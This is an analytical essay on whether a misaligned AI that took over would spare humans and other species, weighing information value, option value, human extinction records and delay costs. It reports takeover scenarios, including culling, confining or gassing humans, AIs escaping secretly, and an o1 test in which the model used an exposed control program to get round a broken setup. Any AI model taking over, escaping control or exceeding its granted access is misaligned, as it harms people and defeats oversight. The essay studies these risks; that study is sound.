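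3. To improve it, the AI has to meet complexity that it has not yet compressed. Its own simulations cannot supply any, because it already has the rules that generate them.
4. Complexity outside simulations is rare. Stars and gas planets have little, and life on Earth and human civilisation are the richest known source.
5. An AI that killed humanity would therefore destroy data that it might need.

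For example, a paperclip maximiser spreading through space might meet a screwdriver maximiser. Any pattern it had learned from human civilisation might help it win, however small the chance. The essay adds that interference spoils data, so the AI might leave secretly for space, spare the Earth and watch it from a distance. People might never find out that it had escaped. But the essay ranks the AI's interest in information below its own survival, so that interest would not protect people who threaten it.

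The third step is doubtful. AlphaZero, a program given only the rules of chess and Go, became better than any human by playing against itself. The essay treats this sort of learning as working out the implications of what a program already has, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know all those implications, and they can be what it needs to win. The fourth step equates complexity with useful information. Radio static is too complex to compress, yet studying it teaches you nothing about anything else.

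One commenter asked how likely it was that a flourishing society of happy humans was the best arrangement of molecules for producing surprises. An AI might get more surprises by forcing people to be creative, engineering a more obedient species or building some chaotic machine. The reply was that interference contaminates the data, much as a language model's output contaminates the text used to train the next one. That is a good answer if the AI wants to know what human societies do when left alone, but not if it just wants new ideas, because their source wouldn't matter.

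The essay cites the environmental movement, the protection of isolated islanders in the Indian Ocean and the sterilising of Mars probes as evidence that powerful beings come to value complexity. The probes are the best example, because scientists sterilise them partly to avoid mistaking Earth's microbes for Martian ones. Governments keep visitors away from isolated peoples mainly to protect those peoples from disease, and many people want to save forests because they love them. An AI might share the scientists' motive but neither of the others.

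### People as a clue to alien minds

An AI that expanded into space might meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built, and humanity is the only technological civilisation it could study beforehand. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, argues that an AI would want to simulate the human past to estimate how often evolved species build AIs and what kinds they build. The simulations could also help it explain why nobody has seen aliens. Chakrabarti (2025) similarly suggests to a future AI that humans could provide data on how evolved creatures behave in groups. Miller and Turchin, in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, suggest that we already live in a simulation, run by a paperclip maximiser that wants to know what sort of AI a species like ours creates.

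In an online discussion of this idea, one defender thought humans could teach an AI so much about alien life that it could study them for billions of years. A critic thought one generation would give it more than enough data. Others pointed out that the AI would already have other AIs to study, and that it could raise a few humans and experiment on them, whereas recorded history is a single case. One also noted that this motive does nothing to ensure that people live well. An AI that wanted accurate simulations of history would include the poverty and early deaths.

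The critics seem right that an AI would need few people to study evolved minds, since it would learn a great deal from the first thousand and almost nothing from the eight-billionth. History is harder to replace because nobody can rerun it to fill a gap in the records, but the AI could keep the records without keeping the people.

*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (If Anyone Builds It) questions whether an AI would be curious at all, since it could test hypotheses without feeling fascinated. If it did value interesting minds, it could probably build some that interested it more than ours. If it wanted a relic of its own history, it might preserve human brains, or a file recording how our atoms were arranged.

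Miller and Turchin suggest that a superintelligence might have blind spots it could not detect itself. Living people, unlike a file, might notice them because their minds developed differently. They cite an experiment in which programs like AlphaZero blundered at Go after researchers added one or two meaningless stones to the board. But people would be worth keeping for this only if they found errors that purpose-built machines missed.

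### Letters to a future AI

Turchin addressed his message to an AI. He posted the first version online in 2017, expecting any AI interested in improving itself to read what people had written about AI. The message contains around forty arguments for sparing humanity. He admits that most are weak but hopes at least one will work. His main audience is what he calls a Young AI, which has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, and so might kill people by mistake or out of fear.

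Several of his arguments rest on irreversibility, since an AI that spares humanity can still kill everyone later but may be unable to bring them back if it does. He therefore advises the AI to put off irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe. If it must kill people, he asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them, so that it can rebuild the people when resources are more plentiful. He estimates that the message has about a 1% chance of making a dangerous AI safer.

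*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, 2023) is a letter to a superintelligent AI that Miller wrote with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, crediting Turchin for several of the ideas. It argues that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, perhaps including a use for people, and that bringing humanity back could take more resources than keeping it. It also offers more training data from people, and asks for a few centuries in which they can find another way to be valuable. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), Miller puts humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40%, and thinks the best hope is that even a misaligned AI would see a practical benefit in keeping people.

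Chakrabarti rewrote the appeal to cover the whole biosphere, arguing that an ecosystem would take a lot of resources to restore. This may be a better argument for preserving forests than the original was for preserving people, because people have already written down much of what they know, while nobody has recorded any forest in enough detail to rebuild it.

Some readers of the appeal found it pointless, because a superintelligence would already know every argument in it. Another thought it might do a little good earlier, as part of the text that shapes a new AI's values, and another worried that it could persuade an AI to keep people alive in conditions that made their lives not worth living. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the more general mistake of starting from a pleasant outcome and then thinking up reasons why an AI might want it. The appeal's forty arguments for one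 conclusion look like the result of that mistake, but some of them could still be correct, and the argument from irreversibility has a respectable history in economics.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision of a landowner who could develop a natural area now or later, but could never restore it. If the owner will learn more about the area's value in the meantime, waiting has an extra benefit, because the owner can still act on the new information. This benefit is a form of option value, the value of being able to choose later when a loss cannot be undone.

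Suppose an AI would gain 10 by clearing a forest today, or 9 by clearing it in ten years. There is a 10% chance that the living forest contains knowledge worth 60, and ten years of research will settle whether it does. If the AI had to choose today between clearing the forest and keeping it forever, it would clear it, since keeping it would be worth only 6 on average (10% of 60). If it waits, it has a 10% chance of getting 60 and a 90% chance of getting 9, which averages 14.1, or 4.1 more than it would gain by clearing the forest today.

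But in nine cases out of ten, the AI still clears the forest in the end. One reader of the appeal, replying as the AI, likewise argued that it would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure, but that it would eventually work out the best strategy, so they should not expect its uncertainty to protect them for long.

Waiting can also be the worse choice. If a rival is gaining on the AI, so that clearing the forest in ten years would bring only 4, waiting brings 9.6 on average. That is less than clearing the forest today would bring, so the AI clears it today.

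### Frozen samples or living frogs

An AI could keep much of the option to use a species' information later by taking samples. Brock put his Yellowstone bacterium in a public collection, and the company that developed the DNA-copying method got its supply there without going back to the spring.

Let *c* be the cost of keeping a living population, *V* the value of the knowledge it might yield, *p* the probability that it does, and *s* the share of that value the AI could get from stored samples. If samples cost almost nothing, the AI will take them in any case, so the living population is worth only what it adds. Keeping it pays if

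*p*(1 − *s*)*V* > *c*.

Imagine a frog that lives only in one square kilometre of forest. Solar panels on that land would supply about 350 million kilowatt-hours a year. If each kilowatt-hour is worth 0.4 cents more than it costs to generate, as in the earlier example, leaving the forest alone for ten years costs $14 million. Suppose the frog has a 1% chance of yielding knowledge worth $10 billion, so *pV* is $100 million.

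| Share captured by samples (*s*) | Added value of living frogs | Cost of the forest | Does the AI keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $14 million | Yes |
| 50% | $50 million | $14 million | Yes |
| 86% | $14 million | $14 million | Makes no difference |
| 95% | $5 million | $14 million | No |

The chance of a discovery matters as much as the quality of the samples. If it were one in 10,000, *pV* would be $1 million, and the AI would clear the forest even if samples were useless. Keeping large animals in the wild would also be hard to justify. Fifty breeding tigresses with 20 square kilometres each need 1,000 square kilometres, which would cost $14 billion over the ten years, so an AI that wanted to study living tigers would put them in a zoo.

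But the frog shares its forest with perhaps thousands of other species. If a thousand of them each had the same chance of yielding something, the cost per species would fall to $14,000, and the forest would be worth keeping unless samples captured more than 99.98% of the value. This is the strongest argument for Farber's view that an AI would value whole ecosystems.

The value of each species as a store of information depends on how much it holds that other species don't. The economists David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid calculated in 1996 that one more species was worth at most about $9,400 to drug companies looking for new compounds. If many species make a useful compound, the companies need only one of them, and if hardly any do, a given species is very unlikely to be one that does. They valued the richest land they studied, in western Ecuador, at about $20 a hectare. A later study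 put it at up to $9,000, assuming that researchers had a good idea where to look. Other economists traced most of the difference to the figures each study had started from. A hectare of solar panels would earn the AI $14,000 every year at the same 0.4 cents. These studies are only a rough guide, because an AI could find uses for species that no drug company would pay for.

### What the samples leave out

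For most species *s* is now zero, because nobody has any samples. Biologists have named a little over two million species, and a common estimate is that nearly nine million exist, not counting bacteria. By the end of 2024 the Earth BioGenome Project, an international effort to sequence the named animals, plants, fungi and their relatives, had about 3,500 high-quality genomes, or roughly one for every 600 named species. Its organizers aim to finish within about ten years for less than $5 billion.

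Storing the genomes would be easy. A genome of a billion letters takes up 250 megabytes, so two million of them would fit on about twenty large hard disks. Finding the species would be harder, so an AI that cared about the data would have a good reason to survey a forest thoroughly before clearing it. The information it preserved would then depend on the kind of samples it took.

| What the AI keeps | What it preserves | What it loses |
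|---|---|---|
| A genome sequence | Instructions for making proteins | The egg or seed needed to start a body, the microbes living in it, all behaviour |
| Frozen cells or seeds | The genome in a cell that may still work | Learned behaviour, relations with other species |
| A scan of a body or brain | Structure at one moment, perhaps including memories | Growth and responses to new conditions |
| A small captive group | Living bodies and some behaviour | Much genetic variety, most culture, wild surroundings |

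Frozen cells may not be enough to bring a species back. The last bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees, died in 2000. Scientists had frozen some of her skin cells, and in 2003 they produced a clone, which died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. A black-footed ferret cloned in 2020 from cells frozen in 1988 survived. In both cases a closely related living animal carried the clone, so an AI that froze cells from every species and then let them all die out would also need artificial wombs.

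Captive groups gradually lose genetic variety. A population with 50 breeding animals loses about 1% of it each generation, and 63% over 100 generations. Culture can disappear much faster. Young regent honeyeaters, rare Australian birds, learn their song from older males, and so few of the birds are left that about one male in eight now sings another species' song. Freezing honeyeater cells would not have preserved the species' own song. Similarly, a fig tree's genome does not record which wasp pollinates it.

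Stored samples also stop evolving. The biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* in 1988. After more than 30,000 generations, one population became able to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which the original bacteria could not do. If he had only frozen the original bacteria, he would not have seen this change. But the experiment needs only a dozen small flasks, so an AI curious about evolution could learn a lot without preserving a rainforest.

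A scan of a person would have to capture the brain. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of very dense memory could hold the information about humans. That seems too low if it includes everyone's mind, but the difference is too small to matter. A brain has around 100 trillion connections between its cells. At 10 bytes each, a list of the connections in eight billion brains would take 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. DNA can in theory store about 4.5 × 10²⁰ bytes per gram, so the DNA needed to store the list would weigh about 18 kilograms. Nobody knows whether such a list would be enough to reconstruct a person. If it isn't, an AI that wanted to be able to bring people back would have to store much more.

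### Being kept for study

Recording an animal's biology in detail can require killing it. Researchers made the complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, from a brain cut into about 7,000 slices. They had no way to get the same map from a living fly. A species' scientific value can also hasten its extinction. As the great auk, a flightless seabird, became rare, museums and collectors paid more for specimens, and in 1844 hunters killed the last known breeding pair to sell to a dealer.

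One writer answered the appeal of 2023 with a counter-appeal, also addressed to a future AI. He complained that the appeal gave no figures for its claim that bringing humanity back might take more resources than keeping it. He doubted the claim, given what it takes to sustain eight billion people. He accepted that an AI might find a use for humans later, but thought a few thousand would be enough, just as conserving sloths does not require a billion sloths. The AI could keep them in a space habitat, along with breeding groups of any other species it wanted, and cut off the air or release sedatives if the people rebelled. For some research it might need only their brains. Once it had taken everything of value from the Earth, including new genes, it could sterilise the planet so that no survivors could build a rival.

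His plan would prevent human extinction but kill more than 999,999 people in every million. It would suit an AI interested in human biology, but not one that wanted to study civilisation. People speak about 7,000 languages, and many would have no speakers left if the AI kept only 5,000 people. The AI also couldn't learn much about cities or markets from a village-sized group in a space station. To learn how large societies work, it would need millions of people, at least until it could simulate such societies well.

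An AI might likewise leave wild species only part of their range, for example by keeping a tenth of a forest for research and covering the rest with solar panels. As a rule of thumb, the number of species in an area grows with roughly the fourth root of its size, so that tenth would hold about 56% of the forest's species at first. More would die out later in the isolated remnant.

Even a large population kept for study might live badly. An AI that wanted to observe people undisturbed would have no reason to cure malaria, and one that preferred experiments might cause a famine to see how people responded.

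## What human dominance has done to other species

No AI has ever controlled a planet, so any claim about why one would keep or destroy living things is a prediction. The nearest thing to direct evidence is how humans have treated other species, because no other animal can stop people from using the Earth as they like. But people rarely act together, so humanity is a dominant agent only in a loose sense.

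### Who is left, by weight

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each major group of living things contains. Humans account for about 0.01% of the total, but humans and their livestock outweigh all wild mammals by more than twenty to one. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed estimate for the wild species. The table shows both sets of figures in millions of tonnes of live weight, which is about six times the weight of the carbon.

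| Mammals | 2018 census | 2023 revision | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 360 | 400 | 36% |
| Livestock (with pets in 2023) | 600 | 650 | 59% |
| Wild, on land | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| Wild, at sea | 25 | 40 | 3% |

Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains how the researchers calculated the later figures. For humans, they multiplied the world population by 50 kilograms, an average that includes children. For livestock, they multiplied United Nations counts by typical weights in each region. Wild mammals were much harder to estimate, because population totals existed for only about 6% of land species. Those species make up most of the weight, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

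Another team scaled up local population densities instead and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that this method gives far larger populations than most scientists accept, and that ten species accounted for about 85% of the weight. Even if the higher figure is right, wild mammals make up less than a tenth of the weight of all mammals.

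According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute reports that wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while humans and their animals have grown to 1,100 million. About half the large land mammal species had already died out between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, partly because of humans. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals now weigh a seventh of what they did before those extinctions. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* objects that this comparison depends on a very uncertain estimate from 2008. If the ancient herds were larger than that estimate, the loss has been even greater.

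A species can lose most of its members without dying out. Wild marine mammals have lost about 70% of their total weight since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species. People have also roughly halved the weight of the world's plants since civilisation began. An AI could similarly eliminate most of the world's living matter while many species survived.

### How many species have died out

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the main list of threatened and extinct species. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) found 989 species recorded as extinct since 1500 in IUCN records, about 0.6% of the 163,000 species assessed. Of the 22,760 genera (groups of closely related species) assessed, 102 had died out, and three-quarters of those had lived only on islands.

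*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes a second study by the same pair, which examined the causes of 912 extinctions. On islands, the most common cause was animals people had brought with them, such as rats, pigs and goats. On continents, it was habitat loss, though hunting and other overuse also did great damage.

Biologists usually give extinction rates per million species-years, the number of species that would die out in a year if there were a million of them. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* puts the natural background rate at 0.1 to 1, and the rate over the past 500 years at 150 to 260. The higher rate implies that 7.5 to 13% of all species have gone extinct in that time. The IUCN's list implies a rate of only about 12.

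The extinction estimates differ mostly because of disagreement about species that nobody has checked. Some specialists in snails and other molluscs extrapolate from the species they know best and argue that most extinctions go unrecorded. About 300 of the roughly 6,000 mollusc species that biologists have evaluated are extinct, and tens of thousands more await evaluation. Records can also overcount extinctions. Discover gives the example of the Lord Howe stick insect, which biologists had thought extinct for decades before it turned up alive in 2001. Even the low estimate is at least twelve times the background extinction rate.

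In 2025, biologists also argued about whether extinctions are speeding up. Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich had earlier used data on land vertebrates to report that the loss of genera was accelerating rapidly. Wiens and Saban replied that these animals make up less than 2% of known species. They found that the loss of genera across all groups peaked between the 1870s and the 1900s. Including 37 genera that might be extinct didn't move the peak. Wiens gives conservation as one reason for the decline since then. Ceballos and Ehrlich told CNN that the species lost in the last century would normally have taken thousands of years to disappear.

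Both sides could be right, because the extinction rate can be past its peak and still be far above normal. The rate may have fallen partly because the most vulnerable species, such as flightless birds preyed on by rats, were already extinct. Matthews (2026), in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity*, notes that people had caused many island extinctions before 1500. Saban and Wiens themselves warn against using past extinctions to predict future ones, since most threatened species now live on continents, where their main problem is habitat loss.

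A common definition of a mass extinction is the loss of at least three-quarters of species in under two million years. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, conclude that humans have done far less damage than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but probably more than most extinction events since. *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction* extrapolates that a loss of three-quarters of species would take about 2,600 to 35,000 years. An AI whose industry doubled every year could make the planet too hot for most species in thirteen years.

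Hardly anyone intended these extinctions. The sailors who let rats ashore did not mean to harm the local birds. The Falkland Islands wolf, which died out in 1876, is closer to a deliberate case because settlers poisoned it, but they did so to protect their sheep. These cases show that an agent can wipe out a species without disliking it.

### Chickens, butterflies, viruses and condors

People have multiplied the species they find useful. The chicken descends from the red junglefowl, a forest bird of southern Asia, and about 26 billion are now alive at any time. Poultry probably weigh more than twice as much as all wild birds, although estimates of the wild birds' total weight range from 5 to 24 million tonnes, according to Our World in Data.

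Most of these chickens live badly. A chicken can live for several years, but farmers usually kill those they raise for meat at about six weeks. Breeders have made these birds grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Many laying hens live in cages that give each bird less floor than a sheet of A4 paper. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks from laying breeds each year because they produce no eggs and too little meat. A farmer earns money from eggs and meat, so a hen's discomfort affects his profit only if it lowers output. Similarly, an AI that kept people for their work would have an incentive to make them comfortable only if discomfort lowered their output.

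An animal's usefulness to people does not necessarily protect the wild species it was bred from. Cattle make up 38% of all mammals by weight, but the aurochs, the wild ox from which people bred them, died out in Poland in 1627. An AI might likewise breed a more obedient kind of human and let the rest die out.

Farm animals stay numerous only until people find a better substitute. Soares's warning that cultured meat could make cows disappear also applies to chickens. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he extends it to trade, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into better trading partners. But a substitute for one species can help others. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* reports that livestock occupy 26% of the world's land, and cites an estimate that cultured meat could free up to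 99% of the land now used for meat production. Forests could grow back on old pasture if people had no other use for it, but an AI that was still expanding would more likely turn it into a solar farm.

The Xerces blue, a small butterfly, lived on the coastal sand dunes of San Francisco. Its caterpillars fed on a few dune plants, and ants guarded them in return for a sugary liquid. As the city grew, builders covered the dunes with streets and houses, and the last reliable sightings date from the early 1940s. Introduced ants may also have contributed to its extinction. Nobody had anything against the butterfly, and a modest reserve might have saved it. In 2024, scientists released a related species, the silvery blue, on restored dunes in the city to fill the Xerces blue's ecological role. This may restore the benefits of having a butterfly there, but the Xerces blue is still extinct.

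People have also exterminated a few harmful things on purpose. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. From 1967, health workers traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. This campaign could succeed because the virus infects only humans, so animals could not reintroduce it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and ending the disease has saved more than that every year in vaccines and treatment. Eradication was therefore much cheaper than controlling the virus for ever, and Soares expects an AI to reason the same way about people who could build a rival. One American and one Russian laboratory still keep the virus in freezers, because governments have repeatedly put off destroying it in case researchers need it.

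The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. A female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, her eggs never hatch. American scientists used radiation to sterilise huge numbers of males and released them from aircraft. Between the 1950s and 2006, the United States and its neighbours used this method to drive the fly out of North and Central America. They stopped at Panama because holding a barrier on a narrow strip of land was much easier than clearing South America. In 2023 the fly began spreading north again, and it reached Mexico in late 2024. If an AI confined people to one region and they got out in a similar way, it might decide to kill them, or it might only build a better barrier.

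The California condor is a huge vulture that survives mainly because people like having it around. Only 22 were left in 1982. Biologists caught the last wild ones by 1987 and bred them in zoos, and there are now more than 500, most of them wild again. The work has cost around $5 million a year, or roughly $10,000 a year per bird. In his comments on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano cited the environment as one of many things most societies would give up more than a trillionth of their resources for. A trillionth would be about $100 a year for all humanity, and spending on condors alone is about 50,000 times that.

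The care given to condors did not extend to a louse species that seems to have lived only on them. Vets treated the captured birds for lice, and nobody has found that species since.

Much cheaper rescues have failed because nobody acted in time. In early 2009, experts urged the Australian government to catch the last few Christmas Island pipistrelles, a species of bat, and breed them. The government gave permission in July. By late August the team could find only one bat, and they never caught it. The work would have cost a rich country very little, and no industry depended on the bats dying out. A dominant agent can have the money and some wish to save a species, and still let it die out because other matters seem more urgent.

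Most wild species would be to an AI what butterflies are to humans, neither useful nor dangerous, but living on land it might want. People would be in a more unusual position, because the same engineer could be as useful to the AI as a hen is to us and as dangerous to it as a virus is to us.

### How far the comparison holds

Most species have survived humans so far, but many did so because people had no use for their habitat or could not reach it. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that an AI would spare them. Bacteria deep underground make up a large share of all bacteria by weight, and few people have ever disturbed them. Most of the ocean floor is too deep to farm or build on. An AI with better machines could use these places, so being hard to reach would no longer protect the species living there.

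Humans also have reasons to protect nature that an AI may lack. They die if they ruin their supply of food or breathable air, they can't build working substitutes for most organisms, and many people like animals enough to keep horses they no longer need for work. An AI without those reasons could treat other species considerably worse than humans have.

An AI might do better in other ways. Many extinctions were accidents that a more knowledgeable agent would have foreseen, such as those caused by the arrival of rats on islands. Others happened because people competed. A whaling crew that spared a whale usually left it for another crew, so each crew had a reason to kill as many as it could. Governments agreed to stop most commercial whaling in the 1980s, and marine mammals have recovered a little. A single AI would have no rivals and could stop without getting forty governments to agree. Several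 AIs might have the same trouble as the whalers. One commenter on Soares's essay doubted that AIs would coordinate with one another any more easily than humans do.

But good coordination does not always save a species. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a sole owner of all the whales might profit by exterminating them. Suppose there are 100,000 whales worth $10,000 each, and the owner can take 3,000 a year, worth $30 million, without reducing their numbers. Killing them all brings in $1 billion at once, which earns $50 million a year at 5% interest. The owner has a reason to stop only if the last whales cost more to find than they are worth, or if he values them alive. An AI whose factories double every year earns a return of about 100% on investment, and almost no wild population grows that fast.

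An AI might also leave more room for wildlife by wasting less than people do, but if it wanted as much output as possible, it would use the land it saved to produce more. Wasting less can also remove the scraps that some wild animals depend on. Sparrows, for example, eat spilled grain and tend to do worse on farms that spill less of it.

An AI that cared about people as some humans care about wildlife might still change them. Soares pointed out, in reply to Christiano, that humans who decided to preserve nature might alter it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals, so that nothing starved and no hawk caught a mouse. He similarly expects an AI that cared slightly about something like humans to keep an altered imitation of humanity, and he counts that outcome as the AI having killed us.

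## What it would cost to spare life, and whether an AI would pay

People spend about one twenty-millionth of the world's income on keeping condors alive. An AI that controlled the Earth might be able to keep humanity alive with a much smaller share of what it could eventually own. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. The same shares of the world's income today would be $100,000 and $100 a year. Because the gain would be so small, he argued, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh it. He therefore thought the argument should be about whether an AI would have such a preference.

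For an AI, the main disadvantage of sparing life is delay. Christiano thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's industry by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimated that keeping people alive would delay the AI by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

### How delay becomes lost galaxies

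The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. A ship that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. If it left a year later, that limit would be about one light year closer. For a small change, the percentage drop in a sphere's volume is three times the drop in its radius, so the reachable volume would shrink by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion and estimates that some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. At his rate, an AI that waited would lose access to about one galaxy every three months.

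Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing people by how much an AI would have to give up. It would give up the most by keeping the whole Earth in good condition, less by keeping people in shelters, and the least by keeping only uploads, which are computer copies of human minds. An AI that chose shelters could build at full speed until it had enough factories to make them, pause while it moved everyone inside, and then carry on, even if its industry boiled the oceans. To keep the whole Earth livable, it would have to expand more in space, which Greenblatt has guessed would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

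| What the AI keeps | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Earth | 1 to 3 years | 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 1.7 billion | 4 to 12 |
| Humans in shelters | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | a third of one |
| Uploads only | about 2 days | 1 in a trillion | a fiftieth of one |

Greenblatt gave the share for uploads, and the delay follows from it. Christiano's range corresponds to a delay of two days to five years. All these figures assume an AI that wants as many galaxies as possible and does not mind waiting for them.

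### The price in rock

Turchin instead estimated how much matter it would take to spare humanity. He allowed ten tonnes of space habitat for each person, or about 100 billion tonnes for everyone. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and he counts it as only half of the easily accessible solid material in the inner solar system. Housing humanity would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of that material. He writes this as "10E-11", which in standard notation means one part in ten billion. He calls it the "price" of human atoms, but it is the amount of material needed to house people. The atoms in their bodies weigh about 400 million tonnes, or one part in 30 trillion of the same material.

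Ten tonnes a person is a low estimate. By Turchin's figures, the International Space Station uses fifty tonnes a person, though its crew's food comes from Earth. At 1,000 tonnes a person, the share would still be less than one part in a billion.

Leaving the whole Earth alone looks like a large sacrifice on this measure, because the AI would give up half the local rock. Turchin thinks the planet would be doomed if an AI were in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere. He also points out that the Earth's gravity makes it harder to mine than the asteroids. Pulling the planet apart would take at least 2 × 10³² joules, about a week of the Sun's entire output. Turchin's figure is compatible with Greenblatt's, because local rock is scarce only until the AI's machines reach other stars. An AI that could expand across galaxies would mainly lose time by sparing the Earth and building with something else.

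### A billionaire and $77

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence that didn't care about us wouldn't spare us just because doing so would take little of its energy. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which first appeared on Twitter, responds to people who expect a superintelligence to leave us alone because the solar system is so big. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a hole for the Earth's sunlight. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault would lose the same share of his $170 billion by giving you $77, but he won't do it. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even without the hole, since eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

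Several readers disliked the analogy. One estimated that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, over a million times the share in question. Yudkowsky answers that a rich man spends money on what he cares about. If Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. Another reader objected that people would only be asking to keep what they already have, not to be given a present. A third imagined a later AI replying that if it gave humans a planet, every earlier generation of AI would want one too.

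The analogy refutes the argument from size, which is all Yudkowsky claims for it. An AI with no wish to spare the Earth won't do so just because it has plenty of resources. But the analogy doesn't help estimate how likely an AI is to have that wish, and rich agents often have quite a few wishes, as Arnault's charitable giving illustrates.

Yudkowsky also explains in the essay why he expects some AI to take all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He argues that an AI company would regard an unambitious system as a failure and build another. He cites a test in which OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A fault in the test kept the target computer from starting, so the model looked around the network, found a control program that someone had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the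 text. Yudkowsky argues that training a model to solve hard problems trains it to keep going when a problem looks impossible. The test is good evidence of persistence at a task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want ever more energy after the task was done. He adds, however, that even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work.

### Why an AI might care slightly

In the discussion under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argued that AIs might have a very small amount of kindness, by which he meant a willingness to let weak creatures that already exist have what they want. He thought humans would collectively give up more than a millionth of their resources for this. Because humans are the only example we have of minds as clever as ours, he argued, it would be odd to feel sure that AIs will have a million times less kindness than we do.

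Christiano also argued that a trained mind's preferences are probably a jumble, and that the more separate preferences it has, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Training would do almost nothing to remove a preference that takes a billionth of the AI's resources to satisfy, because such a preference would hardly ever change its behaviour. He added that AIs learn from human writing, in a setting where being nice to people is rewarded. He could see the chance that an AI would care slightly about people falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

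Yudkowsky's side replies that human kindness had many particular causes. Our ancestors lived among relatives and allies, needed to trade favours, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI shares none of this history. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds could have some of them without the rest. But he found one difference between evolution and AI training persuasive. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever, and it had little time to remove the kindness after they became clever. Developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer, so kindness could disappear if it became a handicap in training.

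A takeover would be strong evidence that the AI did not care deeply about people, but only moderate evidence that it did not care even slightly. One reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thought that getting an AI to care about people at all is so hard that if developers managed it, there would probably be no takeover, so a takeover would mean they had failed badly. But an AI can care too little to obey people and still care enough to leave them alive, just as most people building a road through a wood would stop for a child on the path without letting the child decide where the road goes.

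### A share of everything, or a fixed price

Greenblatt's argument assumes that an AI that cared slightly about human survival would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for it, however much that turned out to be. An AI might instead put a fixed value on human survival and compare it with what else it could do with those resources. It might then choose to keep them, because even a tiny share of the total, such as a third of a galaxy, contains some 30 billion stars.

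To illustrate an AI that cares slightly about people, the same reader supposed that it loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it can use. Killing everyone would then lose it 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars. He thought this would be enough for the AI to slow its industry a little and spare people. But at a loss of four galaxies a year, with 100 billion stars in each, a delay of about ten minutes loses the AI 8 million stars, so it would not wait even an hour. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each life at about four stars instead of a thousandth of one.

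Humans seem to have both kinds of preference. Someone who prefers peaches to apples may never buy an apple, however rich he gets, because he can always buy more peaches. Yet hardly anyone would wipe out an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, even after learning how many galaxies there were. An AI that judges only the final arrangement of matter would treat people like the apples, and might never spare them however many resources it had. People would be much safer with an AI that objects to the act of killing.

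### Care for something that is not quite us

Soares expects that an AI that cared slightly about humans would preserve only an altered copy of humanity, and *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, explains why. An AI's preferences would affect one another, so an AI that liked having humans around would probably still want to change them in some ways, much as people who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children.

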